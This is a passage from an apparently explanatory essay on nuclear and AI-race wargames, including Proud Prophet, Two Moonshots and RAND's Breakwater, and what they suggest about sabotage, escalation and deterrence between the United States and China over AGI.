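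The 1983 nuclear war game Proud Prophet went very differently. Schelling helped design it, and the American secretary of defense took part. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, the American side used limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet side to stop, but the Soviet side took them as an attack on its country and responded with an all-out nuclear attack. The game ended with about half a billion dead. Americans played the Soviet leaders, so the game is weak evidence of how Moscow would have reacted. But it shows that even people with the same language and training could disagree about what a limited strike meant.

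In the Two Moonshots exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players advised the American government on a race with China. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. This fits Burdette and Demelash's account of dangerous beliefs. It also suggests that the officials most convinced of the case for MAIM might be the least willing to escalate gradually.

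RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study this more directly. Players compete in the AI race, and the designers look at when they use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what eases or intensifies the competition. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, which are much too little evidence to estimate the chance that sabotage leads to war.

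In the exercises Abecassis took part in, both sides sabotaged each other covertly and carried on, which is mildly encouraging about escalation but less so about deterrence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington, recommends an exercise in which American officials would work out when and how to interfere with a Chinese AGI project. It also wants them to prepare to steal the technology if China succeeds first. The exercise would be most informative if the organisers let the Chinese team retaliate outside AI, for instance around Taiwan, where China would have more ways to hurt the United States than in a contest over datacentres.
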